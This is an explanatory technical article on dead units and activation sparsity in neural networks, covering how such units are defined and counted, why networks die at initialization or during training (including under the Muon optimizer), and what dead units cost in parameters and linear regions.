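# Dead units and activation sparsity in neural networks: effects on capacity and adversarial robustness

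## Dead units, sparse activations and adversarial perturbations

An artificial neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its input numbers and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to each sum. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and each coordinate of a hidden layer is a unit, or neuron. In many trained networks, most units output zero on any single input, a property called activation sparsity. Some units, called dead units, output zero on every input in a large collection.

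Someone who knows a network can often find an adversarial perturbation, a change to an input that is too small to matter to a person but makes the network err. Inactive units affect these attacks because a unit that outputs zero adds nothing to the network's answer and blocks the gradient, the list of slopes that both training and most attacks follow. Whether inactive units make a network harder or easier to fool depends a good deal on which inputs would switch them on.

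### Why an inactive unit gets no gradient

Unit i of a hidden layer receives inputs x₁ to xₙ and computes the pre-activation zᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + … + wᵢₙxₙ + bᵢ, where training adjusts the weights wᵢⱼ and the bias bᵢ. With the rectified linear unit (ReLU) as the activation function, the output is hᵢ = max(0, zᵢ). ReLU has slope 1 for positive zᵢ and slope 0 for negative zᵢ. The slope is undefined at zᵢ = 0 and is usually set to 0 there.

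Training lowers a loss L, a measure of the network's error, by moving each weight against its slope. The chain rule gives that slope in one line:

∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = ∂L/∂hᵢ × ReLU′(zᵢ) × xⱼ

If zᵢ is negative, the middle factor is zero, so the product is too, however large the error. The bias has the same formula with 1 in place of xⱼ. *Understanding Artificial Neural Network's Behavior from Neuron Activation Perspective* (2024) notes that the number of training examples that switch a unit on is also the number of examples that can update its weights, which is zero for a dead unit.

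Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, concludes that ordinary training cannot switch a dead unit back on. This is right for Norton's networks, where the layers below never change, but too strong in general. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, split any change in a unit's average pre-activation into contributions from its weights, its bias and its inputs. Death stops the loss gradient from moving the weights and bias, but the inputs can still drift as earlier layers train, and may occasionally drift far enough to revive the unit.

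### Dead, dormant, rarely active, or off for now

*Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (Rister and Rubin, 2020) defines a dead unit geometrically. A ReLU unit is off for inputs that satisfy w·x + b ≤ 0, which all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and it is dead if the whole input set lies on that side. Whether a unit is dead therefore depends on the input set. A first-layer unit with any non-zero weight is on for some real input, so it can be dead only relative to a smaller set, such as the training set. A deeper unit can be dead for every possible network input. It receives the outputs of earlier ReLUs, which are never negative, so it always stays off if its weights and bias are all negative.

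*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) records activations in a table with a row for each unit and a column for each sampled input. An entry is 1 if the unit is on for that input and 0 if it is off. A unit is dead on the sample if its row is all zeros. If its row is all ones, the unit is always on and acts on those inputs as if it had no activation function. The layer's activation sparsity is the share of zeros in the table.

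A layer of 100 units can be 90 percent sparse with no dead units, if different inputs activate different sets of ten, or with 90 dead units, if the same ten are active for every input. Trained T5 language models resemble the first case. *Sharing Matters* (2024) reports a similar pattern for language models on a fact-recall task, where fewer than 10 percent of the units that are off for a given example stay off across all the examples.

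A unit can be off for many inputs without being dead. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied OPT, a family of language models that use ReLU, and found 5,351 units in the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters, that respond to a handful of tokens (words or pieces of words) and almost nothing else. These units are alive, but a small sample of text could easily contain none of the tokens that activate them. Units can also be dead for some classes of input and alive for others, as were between 51 and 79 percent of the units in one late layer of the networks in *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026).

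Dormancy is a looser idea than deadness. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) score each unit by dividing its average absolute output by the layer's mean of those averages. A unit is τ-dormant if its score is at most τ. (They write that the scores in a layer sum to 1, but by their formula the scores average 1.) With τ = 0, a dormant unit is one that is dead on the sample. With a larger τ, dormancy depends on a unit's output relative to the rest of its layer, which can mislead. Suppose that in a layer of 100 units, one has an average absolute output of 1,000 and the other 99 have an average of 1. Each of the 99 scores about 0.09, so at τ = 0.1 nearly the whole layer is dormant, even though every unit may often be active.

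Kutomanov notes that multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant does not change the network's function. This rescaling changes dormancy scores but not whether the unit is dead.

He and Liu (2025), in *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a second condition by calling a unit silent only if both its output and the gradient reaching its incoming weights are near zero. A ReLU unit that outputs exactly zero on every input meets the gradient condition automatically. The gradient condition matters for units with small non-zero outputs, which may still be learning.

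Activation sparsity is different from weight sparsity and gradient sparsity. Weight sparsity is the share of connections set to zero, usually by pruning, and a network with few connections can still have every unit on. Gradient sparsity concerns slopes instead of outputs. In ReLU, activation and gradient sparsity occur together because a unit that is off has zero output and zero slope. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, separate the two because they don't always occur together with other activation functions, and report experiments in which activation sparsity disappears while gradient sparsity persists.

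### Linear regions and attacks

Each column of the units-by-inputs table is an activation pattern, which lists the units that are on and off for one input. (Peng and colleagues use the same phrase for the output values.) For a fixed pattern, each ReLU either passes its pre-activation through unchanged or outputs zero, so the network is a linear function plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. Crossing a boundary between regions switches at least one unit on or off, which can abruptly change the network's slope.

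An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an input x, limited in size and chosen to make the network err. The limit is usually an l∞ budget ε, which allows each coordinate of x to change by at most ε. Every pixel of an image may therefore change, but only slightly.

The standard way to look for such a δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the slope of the loss with respect to each input coordinate, moves each coordinate a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any coordinate that is now more than ε from its original value. If the inputs have a permitted range, the attacker also clips them to it. The attacker repeats these steps, often from several random starting points. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated ε. It is an upper bound on accuracy under the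 worst possible perturbation, since a better attack may find errors that PGD missed.

The input slopes contain the same ReLU factor as the weight slopes. In a network with one hidden layer and output weights vᵢ, the slope of the output f with respect to xⱼ is the sum of vᵢ × ReLU′(zᵢ) × wᵢⱼ over all units. Units that are off contribute nothing to the sum, so the gradient at x describes the linear region around x and gives no information about a unit that would switch on a short distance away.

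### Counting dead units

Dead units are nearly always counted on a sample, because nobody can test a unit on every possible input. If a unit is on for a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it looks dead on N independent inputs is (1 − p)ᴺ, roughly e^(−pN). *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) counts dead units on 2,000 random images. A unit that responds to one image in 10,000 would look dead on such a sample about 82 percent of the time. Voita and colleagues used more than 20 million tokens, which makes this error far less likely. They found that over 70 percent of units in some layers of the largest OPT model never came on, but they leave open whether those units can never activate or respond only to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

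For a fixed network, adding inputs to a sample can only lower the count of dead units, since a single activation makes a unit alive. Per-batch counts are therefore higher than whole-dataset counts. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) counts a unit as dead if it is inactive throughout one training step, which is about a million tokens. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) compares a per-batch count with one over a window of 10,000 training steps. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a language model's internal activations as sums of a few learned features, and the per-batch count is noisy because rare features look dead. Over a long window, however, the network changes, so a unit that died recently still counts as alive.

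Sample size can reverse an apparent trend. In one experiment in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), the number of dead units fell during training, partly because the evaluation set grew from 5 classes to 100, which gave each unit more chances to activate, and partly because the masking of the output layer changed.

The effect of sample size on the count of dead units depends on how each unit's pre-activations are distributed. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) models them as a normal distribution. Under this model, a unit looks dead on 10,000 inputs if its mean pre-activation is at least about 3.7 standard deviations below zero, and on a million inputs if it is at least about 4.8 below. Only units between those two values are reclassified, and predicted death rates barely change. This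 result does not extend to OPT's token detectors, because the pre-activations of a unit that responds to one rare word are not normally distributed.

The choice of inputs matters as well as their number. Kutomanov uses statistical learning theory to estimate that about 2 million samples are needed, and notes that real data show how units behave in use, while random points from the input space can reveal behaviour that the data never trigger. The choice made little difference when Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, tested the language model Rnj-1 on four datasets of web text, code and mathematics. They found about 5,630 dead units out of 524,288 on each dataset, and 99.7 percent of the dead units they identified were dead on all four. But all four datasets contain ordinary text, so their agreement is weak evidence about inputs designed by an attacker.

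The number of dead units also depends on the threshold. Norton uses two rules, counting a unit as alive if its average output exceeds 0.01 or if it is on for at least 1 percent of inputs. The rules gave the same count in 48 of 54 runs of an agent that plays the video game Breakout, and differed by up to 10 units out of 64 in the other six. Norton warns against comparing counts made with different rules or on different inputs. The choice of threshold matters more in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026), where the dead share on dSprites, a set of synthetic images of simple shapes, rises from about 35 to 49 percent as the threshold goes from 0.0005 to 0.01. For dormancy, Sokar and colleagues use τ = 0, 0.025 and 0.1 for different purposes, and *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) uses 0.01.

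A count also doesn't show whether the agent depends on the units classed as "alive". Norton tests this by forcing groups of units to zero and letting the agent play again. Silencing the "alive" units should ruin the score, but silencing the "dead" ones should leave it about the same. The check passed in the first Breakout experiments, only just passed in Space Invaders, and failed in three other experiments.

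Identifying dead units in a network with smooth activation functions requires a threshold. Many recent language models have replaced ReLU with functions such as SiLU, which multiplies z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), or GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Both approach zero as z becomes very negative but never reach it. At z = −5, SiLU still outputs about −0.03. If only units that always output exactly zero counted as dead, such a network would have essentially none, even if some units contributed very little.

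Nakatsuka and Kubo count a unit as dead if the slope of its activation function is below 10⁻⁶ in absolute value on every evaluation input. A GELU unit meets this criterion once all its pre-activations are below about −5.4, while a SiLU unit needs them below about −16.6. Dewulf and colleagues combine two tests: a very small share of the optimizer's update and an output below 5 percent of the layer's median. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses a different criterion for each family of functions. For tanh, the criterion is how close the output is to the limits of −1 and 1, where the output is large but the slope is almost zero. Outputting nothing and being unable to learn are the same condition for a ReLU unit, but they have to be measured separately for most other functions.

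### A four-unit example

A very small network shows how much a count can leave out. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and every data point lies in the square where both are between −1 and 1. The network accepts any pair of real numbers, though, including pairs outside the square. It has four hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − 1.05)
h₄ = ReLU(x₁ − 3)
f = h₁ − h₂ + 10h₃ + 10h₄

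A positive f means one class and a negative f the other. The table gives the four pre-activations at five points of the square.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Pattern | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.25 | −2.2 | on, on, off, off | 0.4 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.05 | −3 | on, off, off, off | 0.5 |
| (0, −0.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.05 | −3 | off, on, off, off | −0.5 |
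| (−0.8, 0.2) | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.85 | −3.8 | off, off, off, off | 0 |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.05 | −2 | on, on, off, off | −1.0 |

Because x₁ never exceeds 1 in the data, the pre-activation of h₃ is at most 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, and that of h₄ is at most 1 − 3 = −2. Both units are therefore dead on the whole square, not just on these five points. If the data fill the square evenly, h₁ and h₂ are each active for half the inputs, so activation sparsity is 75 percent, and dead units account for two thirds of the zeros.

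On the data, f equals h₁ − h₂, so deleting h₃ and h₄ would change no prediction. The loss gradient is zero for their incoming weights and biases. It is also zero for their two output weights of 10, because the gradient for an output weight is proportional to the unit's output, which is zero on the data. Every counting rule above that uses only the data therefore classifies h₃ and h₄ the same way. But h₃ switches on at a distance of 0.05 beyond the right-hand edge of the square, and h₄ at a distance of 2.

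## How units die at initialization and during training

Random initialization can leave a whole ReLU network dead before training starts. Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, call a network born dead if it starts out giving the same output for every training input. They prove that, with probability one, this happens only when some hidden layer outputs zero on all of those inputs. The layers above then receive the same zeros for every training input, and no gradient passes back through the dead layer. A gradient-based optimizer can therefore do no better than the best constant output, which under squared error is the average of the targets.

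### Born-dead networks

Lu and colleagues bound the probability of a born-dead network by following a single input through it. Suppose the network has L layers, L − 1 of them hidden, and hidden layer l has Nₗ units. The weights are drawn independently from distributions symmetric around zero, as in nearly all standard initializations. The biases are either zero or also symmetric around zero.

1. Pick any non-zero training input x. A born-dead network has a layer that is off for every input, including x. The chance that the network is born dead is therefore at most the chance that some layer is completely off for x.
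2. Suppose x has switched on at least one unit in every layer so far. Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias reverses the sign of its pre-activation, and both versions are equally likely. Each unit in the next layer is therefore off for x with probability 1/2.
3. The units in a layer have independent weights, so all Nₗ of them are off together with probability 2^(−Nₗ). The input gets through the layer with probability 1 − 2^(−Nₗ).
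4. The product of these factors over the hidden layers is the chance that x gets through the whole network. Subtracting it from 1 gives the bound:

P(born dead) ≤ 1 − (1 − 2^(−N₁)) × (1 − 2^(−N₂)) × … × (1 − 2^(−N_(L−1)))

For a 10-layer network, which has nine hidden layers, the upper bound on the probability that the whole network is dead at initialization is 1 − (7/8)⁹, or about 70 percent, at width 3 and 1 − (1023/1024)⁹, or about 0.9 percent, at width 10. In simulations, Lu and colleagues found that about 60 percent of networks were dead at width 3 and under 1 percent at width 10. The bound is too high at width 3 because the argument considers only one input, x, and another input may activate at least one unit in every layer when x does not. For networks that take a single number as input and have zero biases, they also prove a lower bound of about 51 percent at width 3.

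Rister and Rubin bound the opposite probability, that a network with k hidden layers of width n is alive:

(1 − 2^(−n))^k ≤ P(alive) ≤ (1 − 2^(−n²−n))^(k−1)

The left-hand side is equivalent to Lu and colleagues' bound for layers of equal width. The right-hand side comes from one way a network can die, in which all n² weights and n biases of a layer after the first are negative, so the layer always outputs zero. This has probability 2^(−n²−n) for each such layer, and a network can be alive only if it happens in none of the k − 1 layers after the first. At any fixed width, the right-hand side approaches zero as k grows, so a deep enough network is almost certain to be dead at initialization.

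The upper bound on P(alive) is very loose for networks of ordinary depth. With nine hidden layers of width 3, it guarantees only that at least 0.2 percent of networks are dead, when the true figure is about 60 percent. The lower bound is much closer. Rister and Rubin simulated random networks with up to 256 layers and found that P(alive) approached the lower bound as width and depth grew together. They attribute this to deep random layers squeezing the inputs together until either all of them get through the next layer or none do.

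Setting the lower bound equal to a desired probability p gives the width that is enough for a given depth:

n = −log₂(1 − p^(1/k))

For a network to have a 99 percent chance of not being born dead, 10 units per layer are enough with 10 hidden layers, 14 with 100 and 17 with 1,000. The required width grows only with the logarithm of depth. Modern networks have hundreds or thousands of units per layer, so being born dead is a problem for deep, narrow networks but almost never for those in common use.

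Residual connections and batch normalization also help keep networks alive. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a dead layer no longer cuts off the layers above it. Batch normalization shifts each unit's pre-activations to average zero over a batch, so at least one input must switch the unit on. In Rister and Rubin's simulations, batch normalization kept networks alive but did not raise the share of inputs that got through the network. They raised that share by reversing the sign of all of a layer's parameters whenever the layer would have switched off for more than half of the remaining inputs.

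A narrow network can fail to learn even a simple function. One hidden layer with two units can represent |x| exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Lu and colleagues trained 1,000 ReLU networks, each with 10 layers of width 2, to fit |x|. They used He initialization, a standard choice for ReLU networks that draws weights from a normal distribution with mean zero. Of these networks, 93.6 percent collapsed to a constant and only 2.2 percent learned the function.

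Their remedy, randomized asymmetric initialization, breaks the symmetry in step 2. For each unit after the first layer, it picks one incoming weight or the bias at random and draws its value from a distribution with only positive values, which gives the unit a better than even chance of being on. The first layer keeps He initialization because raw inputs can be negative, and a positive weight on a negative input would push the unit towards being off. Collapses on |x| fell to 40.3 percent and successes rose to 37.3 percent. The method lowers the risk at a given depth, but the probability of a born-dead network still tends to 1 as depth grows. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) reports that RAAI, a later asymmetric scheme, also made dying ReLU much less likely but did not eliminate it.

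### Which dead units can recover

A network can contain dead units without being dead as a whole. Shin and Karniadakis (2019), in *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, calculate how many to expect in a network with one hidden layer. If the biases start at zero and the inputs fill a ball around the origin, no unit starts dead, because every unit's on–off boundary passes through the origin. If the biases are random, some boundaries can miss the ball, leaving those units either always on or always off, and the ones that are always off are dead. With one input between −1 and 1, and weights and biases drawn from the same normal distribution, a quarter of the units start dead on average.

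In an experiment from the same paper, zero biases left the fewest units dead but did not give the best fit. Shin and Karniadakis fitted a sum of two sine waves with 500 hidden units. After training, 127 units were dead with random biases and only 3 with zero biases. The zero-bias network fitted the curve well only near the origin, where all its units' boundaries had started. The best fit came from a third method, which places each unit's boundary close to a training input and left 17 units dead. Where the living units switched on mattered more here than how many were dead.

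Dead units differ in their chances of recovery. Shin and Karniadakis call a dead unit permanently dead if, with its present weights and bias, no output from the layers below could switch it on. Otherwise it is tentatively dead. Every dead unit in the first hidden layer is permanently dead, because its inputs are the data, which training does not change. A unit in a deeper layer is permanently dead if its bias and all its incoming weights are zero or negative. If any incoming weight is positive, a dead unit is only tentatively dead, because the lower unit on that connection might later output a number large enough to switch it on.

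At initialization, permanent death is very rare in layers above the first. If a unit has a zero bias and n incoming weights drawn from symmetric distributions, all its weights are negative with probability 2^(−n), which is about 1 in 1,000 for 10 weights and less than 1 in 10³⁰ for 100. So in a wide network, almost every unit that starts dead in these layers could in principle recover.

The second condition for recovery is that every hidden layer contains at least one active unit. If a whole layer is dead, no gradient reaches the layers below it, so the inputs to its units never change. Even when both conditions hold, recovery is only a side effect of training, because the gradient reaches the lower layers through active units alone and is not directed at reactivating dead ones.

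A unit that is off for only some of the data can recover. *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks* (2023) analyses a small network trained on two inputs. A unit that is off for both stays dead permanently, but if it is off for only one, the other input still changes its weights, and the unit can switch back on for the input it was off for.

### How training kills units

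Lu and colleagues estimated from simulations that about 88 percent of the networks with He initialization in the |x| experiment were born dead. Another 5.6 percent of the networks also collapsed, and these must have died during training.

The simplest way for a unit to die during training is a single optimizer step that is too large. Suppose a unit has two inputs that always lie between 0 and 1, weights of 0.5, and a bias of 0.1, so its pre-activation can be as high as 1.1. If its output is too large on one batch and the optimizer lowers the bias by 1.2, the pre-activation is now at most −0.1. The unit is then dead on all its inputs and gets no gradient that could raise the bias again. A step a tenth as large would have left the unit on for most inputs, and later batches could have corrected the bias. A large drop in the weights can also kill a unit.

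Lowering the learning rate is an obvious remedy for dying ReLUs. Another is to use leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative pre-activations, so some gradient always gets through. Lederer (2021) lists both remedies in *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* but considers it unclear how well they work and how much dying ReLUs matter in practice.

Units can also die as their biases drift steadily downward. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) studies networks trained on purely random labels. In the networks that had biases, the biases fell so far that all the hidden units stopped responding to almost every input. L1 penalties, which add the size of each unit's output to the loss, can also kill units. So can training for certified robustness, which aims at a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction.

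#### Slow learning in rarely active units

A unit can learn very slowly without being dead. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, analyse a single ReLU unit whose inputs follow a normal distribution and whose target is a linear function of them. Only inputs that switch the unit on change its weights. Close to the solution, the average error in almost every direction of weight space shrinks at each step by the factor

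1 − η × P(on)

where η is the learning rate and P(on) is the share of inputs for which the unit is active. With η = 0.01, a unit that is on for half its inputs halves its error in about 140 steps, while a unit that is on for 5 percent needs about 1,400. Raising the learning rate is usually not an option, because the error in a few other directions responds more strongly to each step and would start to grow.

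Douglas and Yu conclude that "dying" is mostly slow learning and does not depend on how the weights are initialized. Their formula also covers true death, since when a unit is never active (P(on) = 0), the factor is 1 and the error never shrinks. But they derive the formula for a unit near its solution, and it does not explain how a unit becomes rarely active.

They also measured P(on) in four image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. By the end of training, units in layers without skip connections were generally on for less than half of the inputs. P(on) fell from early layers to late ones in every network except VGG-16, where it was lowest near the middle, with about 20 percent in the eighth layer. Layers with low activity also tended to take longer to settle.

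#### Momentum and small targets

In *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU*, Arnekvist, Carvalho and colleagues (2020) study how active units die. If the components of the input are independent standard normal variables, a unit with weights w and bias b is on with probability Φ(b/‖w‖), where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. When b/‖w‖ is −4, the unit is on for about 3 inputs in 100,000, so its gradient is almost zero and it is effectively stuck.

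Momentum makes it easier for a unit to die. An optimizer with momentum follows a running average of recent gradients instead of the latest one, so it can overshoot the best weights and swing back. With a learning rate of 0.1, the swings begin when the momentum coefficient, the weight given to past gradients, exceeds about 0.7. They are most likely to kill a unit when the targets are small, because the best weights and bias are then close to zero, where a small absolute change can turn b/‖w‖ from positive to very negative.

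Arnekvist and colleagues trained a single unit from many starting points with the targets scaled to a thousandth of their usual size. Most starting points still led to the right solution without momentum, but only small regions did with heavy momentum. In networks trained on four real regression datasets, shrinking the targets produced more dead units with Adam, an optimizer that uses momentum, but not with plain gradient descent. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of momentum, because Adam also divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, which keeps the steps large even when the targets, and therefore the gradients, are tiny.

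Deeper networks, including residual networks with batch normalization, lost more units and lost them faster. Rescaling the targets to a variance of 1 before training avoids the problem, but this is harder in reinforcement learning, where the scale of the targets is often unknown at the start.

### Death under Muon

Dewulf and colleagues describe a different way units can die, in which the optimizer gives some units much smaller updates than others. This happens with Muon, an optimizer for weight matrices that many developers of large language models now use.

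In a language model, each MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer takes in n numbers and feeds them to m hidden units, where m is larger than n. The incoming weights form a matrix with m rows and n columns, which Dewulf and colleagues call tall. Row i holds the incoming weights of unit i. Many recent models have two such matrices, the "up" and "gate" projections, and unit i depends on row i of each. If the optimizer barely changes those rows, the unit barely learns, even if the rest of the layer learns quickly.

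Muon keeps a running average of the gradients, the momentum matrix M, whose singular value decomposition is M = UΣVᵀ. U and V hold directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds their strengths, the singular values. Muon sets these values to 1 and uses the result, UVᵀ, as its update. This matrix, called the polar factor of M, gives weak directions the same strength as strong ones, but does not always equalize row lengths. If no singular value is zero, every row of the polar factor has length 1 when the matrix is square or wide. When it is tall, only the sum of the squared row lengths is fixed, at n, the number of columns, so some rows can have lengths near zero.

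A matrix with three units and two inputs is enough to show this:

| Unit | Row of M | Row of Muon's update (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.01, 0) | (0.01, 0) |

Unit 3's gradients have been a hundred times smaller than those of the other units, and Muon's updates preserve almost all of that imbalance. Adam would have removed most of it, because it rescales the update to each weight separately.

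Dewulf and colleagues turn this into a general bound. The leverage ℓᵢ of row i is the squared length of row i of U, which is also the squared length of row i of the update. Row i of M is row i of U multiplied by ΣVᵀ. Multiplying by Vᵀ does not change a row's length, and multiplying by Σ shrinks it at most by a factor of σₙ, the smallest singular value of M. Row i of M is therefore at least σₙ times as long as row i of U. If row i of M has length at most ε, it follows that

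ℓᵢ ≤ ε² / σₙ²

A unit with small recent gradients gets a small update unless σₙ is also small. In the example, ε is 0.01 and σₙ is 1, so the bound is 0.0001, almost exactly the true leverage.

The small update can then keep later updates small. A unit that hardly changes contributes little to the output, and Dewulf and colleagues suggest that its outgoing weights get small gradients as well. The gradient for the incoming weights passes through the outgoing weights, so it stays small too.

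The paper's own models fit this account. In models trained with Muon, the leverage scores split early into two groups, one near the even share of n/m and one near zero, and the groups hardly changed afterwards. The units with the lowest leverage never recovered. The pattern was the same with squared ReLU as with SwiGLU, a smooth function common in language models.

#### Counts in two published models

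Dewulf and colleagues then looked for dead units in two models that other developers had trained with Muon and released. They froze the weights, ran text through each model for 1,000 steps, and accumulated the gradients as Muon would. They counted a unit as dead if its leverage was below 1 percent of the average in both the up and gate matrices and if its typical output was below 5 percent of the layer's median.

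In Rnj-1, which has 8.3 billion parameters, about 5,630 units were dead, or 1.1 percent of the total. Most were in the early layers, and the share of dead units stayed below 0.1 percent beyond the tenth layer. Laguna-XS.2 has a standard MLP only in its first layer, where about 2,340 of 8,192 units were dead, or 28.6 percent. Its later layers split the MLP into many small "experts", whose incoming matrices are wide instead of tall. Dewulf and colleagues found no dead units in these experts, as their theory predicts.

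These counts are weaker evidence than the training runs, and Dewulf and colleagues call them preliminary. A finished model does not show how its units behaved during training. A unit may have a small gradient because it never learned anything, or because it has learned a useful feature that no longer needs to change. The output condition is meant to separate these cases, and it excludes some units in Rnj-1's later layers that had low leverage but large outputs. But Dewulf and colleagues took the thresholds from their own, smaller models, and they had to guess at suitable text because they knew of no Muon-trained model with both public weights and public training data. Without a matching count for a similar model trained with Adam, the figures also cannot show how many of these deaths Muon caused.

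#### Equalizing the rows

One remedy is to make the rows of the update equally long, which NorMuon, an existing variant of Muon, does by dividing each row by a running average of its size. However, rescaling the rows of a tall polar factor generally makes its singular values unequal again, and Muon is meant to equalize them. Dewulf and colleagues found that models trained better the more accurately Muon computed the polar factor.

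Dewulf and colleagues propose two alternatives. U-NorMuon rescales only the tall matrices and uses the current row lengths instead of a running average. Aurora searches for an update with rows of equal length and equal singular values, which is possible if every row has squared length n/m. It rescales the rows to that length, computes the polar factor of the result, and repeats the two steps two or three times. Both methods prevented dead units in all of their experiments.

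The benefits for the finished models are less clear. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks for models with 340 million and 1.1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The last column is for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 percent.

| Optimizer | Average, 340M | Average, 1.1B | MMLU, 1.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 45.6 | 56.0 | 29.7 |
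| NorMuon | 45.7 | 55.1 | 30.1 |
| U-NorMuon | 45.8 | 55.5 | 29.1 |
| Aurora | 46.4 | 57.2 | 38.8 |

Aurora has the best average at both sizes. But at the larger size, nearly all of its lead over Muon comes from MMLU, and their averages on the other seven benchmarks differ by only 0.1 points. U-NorMuon also eliminated dead units, but its average at the larger size is lower than Muon's. Preventing dead units was evidently not enough to improve the scores, and Aurora's advantage may come as much from its more accurate polar factor as from keeping units alive.

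Other results favour Aurora more clearly. In a public speed contest for training a small language model, it reached the target loss 25 steps sooner than NorMuon. Its advantage over Muon also grew as Dewulf and colleagues made the MLP layers wider, which fits their theory, since wider layers have taller matrices. Aurora's extra computation slowed training of the larger model by about a quarter on one GPU, but by only about 1 percent on eight, where it could run while the GPUs communicated.

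Zhang and Lin (2026) show in *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon* that equalizing the sizes of an update's rows can slow training. If one row of the gradient is much larger than the rest, equalizing the rows turns the update away from the direction that lowers the loss fastest. They prove that, in the worst case, NorMuon needs about m times as many steps as Muon for a matrix with m rows. NorMuon was slower on artificial problems modelled on that case but faster in their language-model training. They conclude that balanced updates do not guarantee faster learning, and that it is still unclear which features of real training make them helpful.

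## What dead units cost a network

Dead units can waste the memory and computation that their weights take up, reduce the range of functions the network can represent, and make it less able to learn when the data or the task changes. All three are often described as a loss of "capacity", but they do not always occur together. For example, a network may predict about as well as before with a third of its units idle, and a network that performs well on its present task may still be slow to learn the next.

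### Idle parameters

In a language model's gated layer, the gate and up matrices (G and U) feed the hidden units, and a third matrix, D, carries their outputs onward:

h = ReLU(xG) × (xU), y = hD

The × multiplies unit by unit, so if a unit's gate is zero on every input, the product is zero whatever its U weights are, and its D weights only multiply zeros. All of that unit's weights are idle. With an input width of 2,048 and a hidden width of 5,632, each hidden unit has 2,048 weights in each of the three matrices, or 6,144 in all, and the layer has about 34.6 million. If 30 percent of the units are dead, about 10.4 million of the layer's weights are idle.

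Dead units waste more weights when one hidden layer feeds directly into another, because a weight between them is idle if the unit at either end is dead. If 30 percent of the units in each layer are dead, only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of the connecting weights are in use.

Deleting a dead unit's weights doesn't change any of the network's outputs on the data, which is why some pruning methods encourage units to die. Neither that fact nor a parameter count shows whether the network would have been better if it had used those weights.

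### Lost linear regions

A dead unit also removes one of the boundaries that divide up the input space. In a network with one hidden layer of m live units and n inputs, these flat boundaries create at most

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,n)

linear regions, where C(m,j) is the number of ways to choose j units from m.

With two inputs, the boundaries are lines. The kth line can cross each of the k − 1 earlier lines once, which divides it into k pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. Starting from an undivided plane, 100 live units can therefore produce 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051 regions, and 70 can produce 2,486. Losing 30 percent of the units roughly halves the maximum. (A dead first-layer unit can still have a boundary outside the data, as h₃ and h₄ did in the four-unit example, so the comparison applies only to the area where the data lie.)

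With more inputs, the maximum falls much faster. If there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum equals 2ᵐ, so each dead unit halves it and 30 dead units divide it by about a billion. The practical loss is far smaller, because a hundred units have about 10³⁰ possible activation patterns but 60,000 training images can produce at most 60,000 of them.

Maximum region counts are even more misleading for deep networks, where they grow exponentially with depth. One construction produces a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth from only 3n + 4 units. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added a little random noise to this network's weights and biases, and most of the linear pieces disappeared. They prove that in randomly initialized networks, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units, whatever the depth. A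 unit adds a boundary each time its pre-activation crosses zero along the line, and random weights rarely produce a pre-activation that crosses zero many times.

In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick estimate that a network with N units and n inputs has on average at most about Nⁿ/n! regions when N is much larger than n. For a network with three layers of 32 units and two inputs, the estimate is 96²/2 = 4,608. They then trained such networks to memorize random labels for points in the plane, a task where having many regions helps. The number of regions rose during training, but only to a small multiple of its starting value. When there were too many points to memorize, training failed instead of producing more regions.

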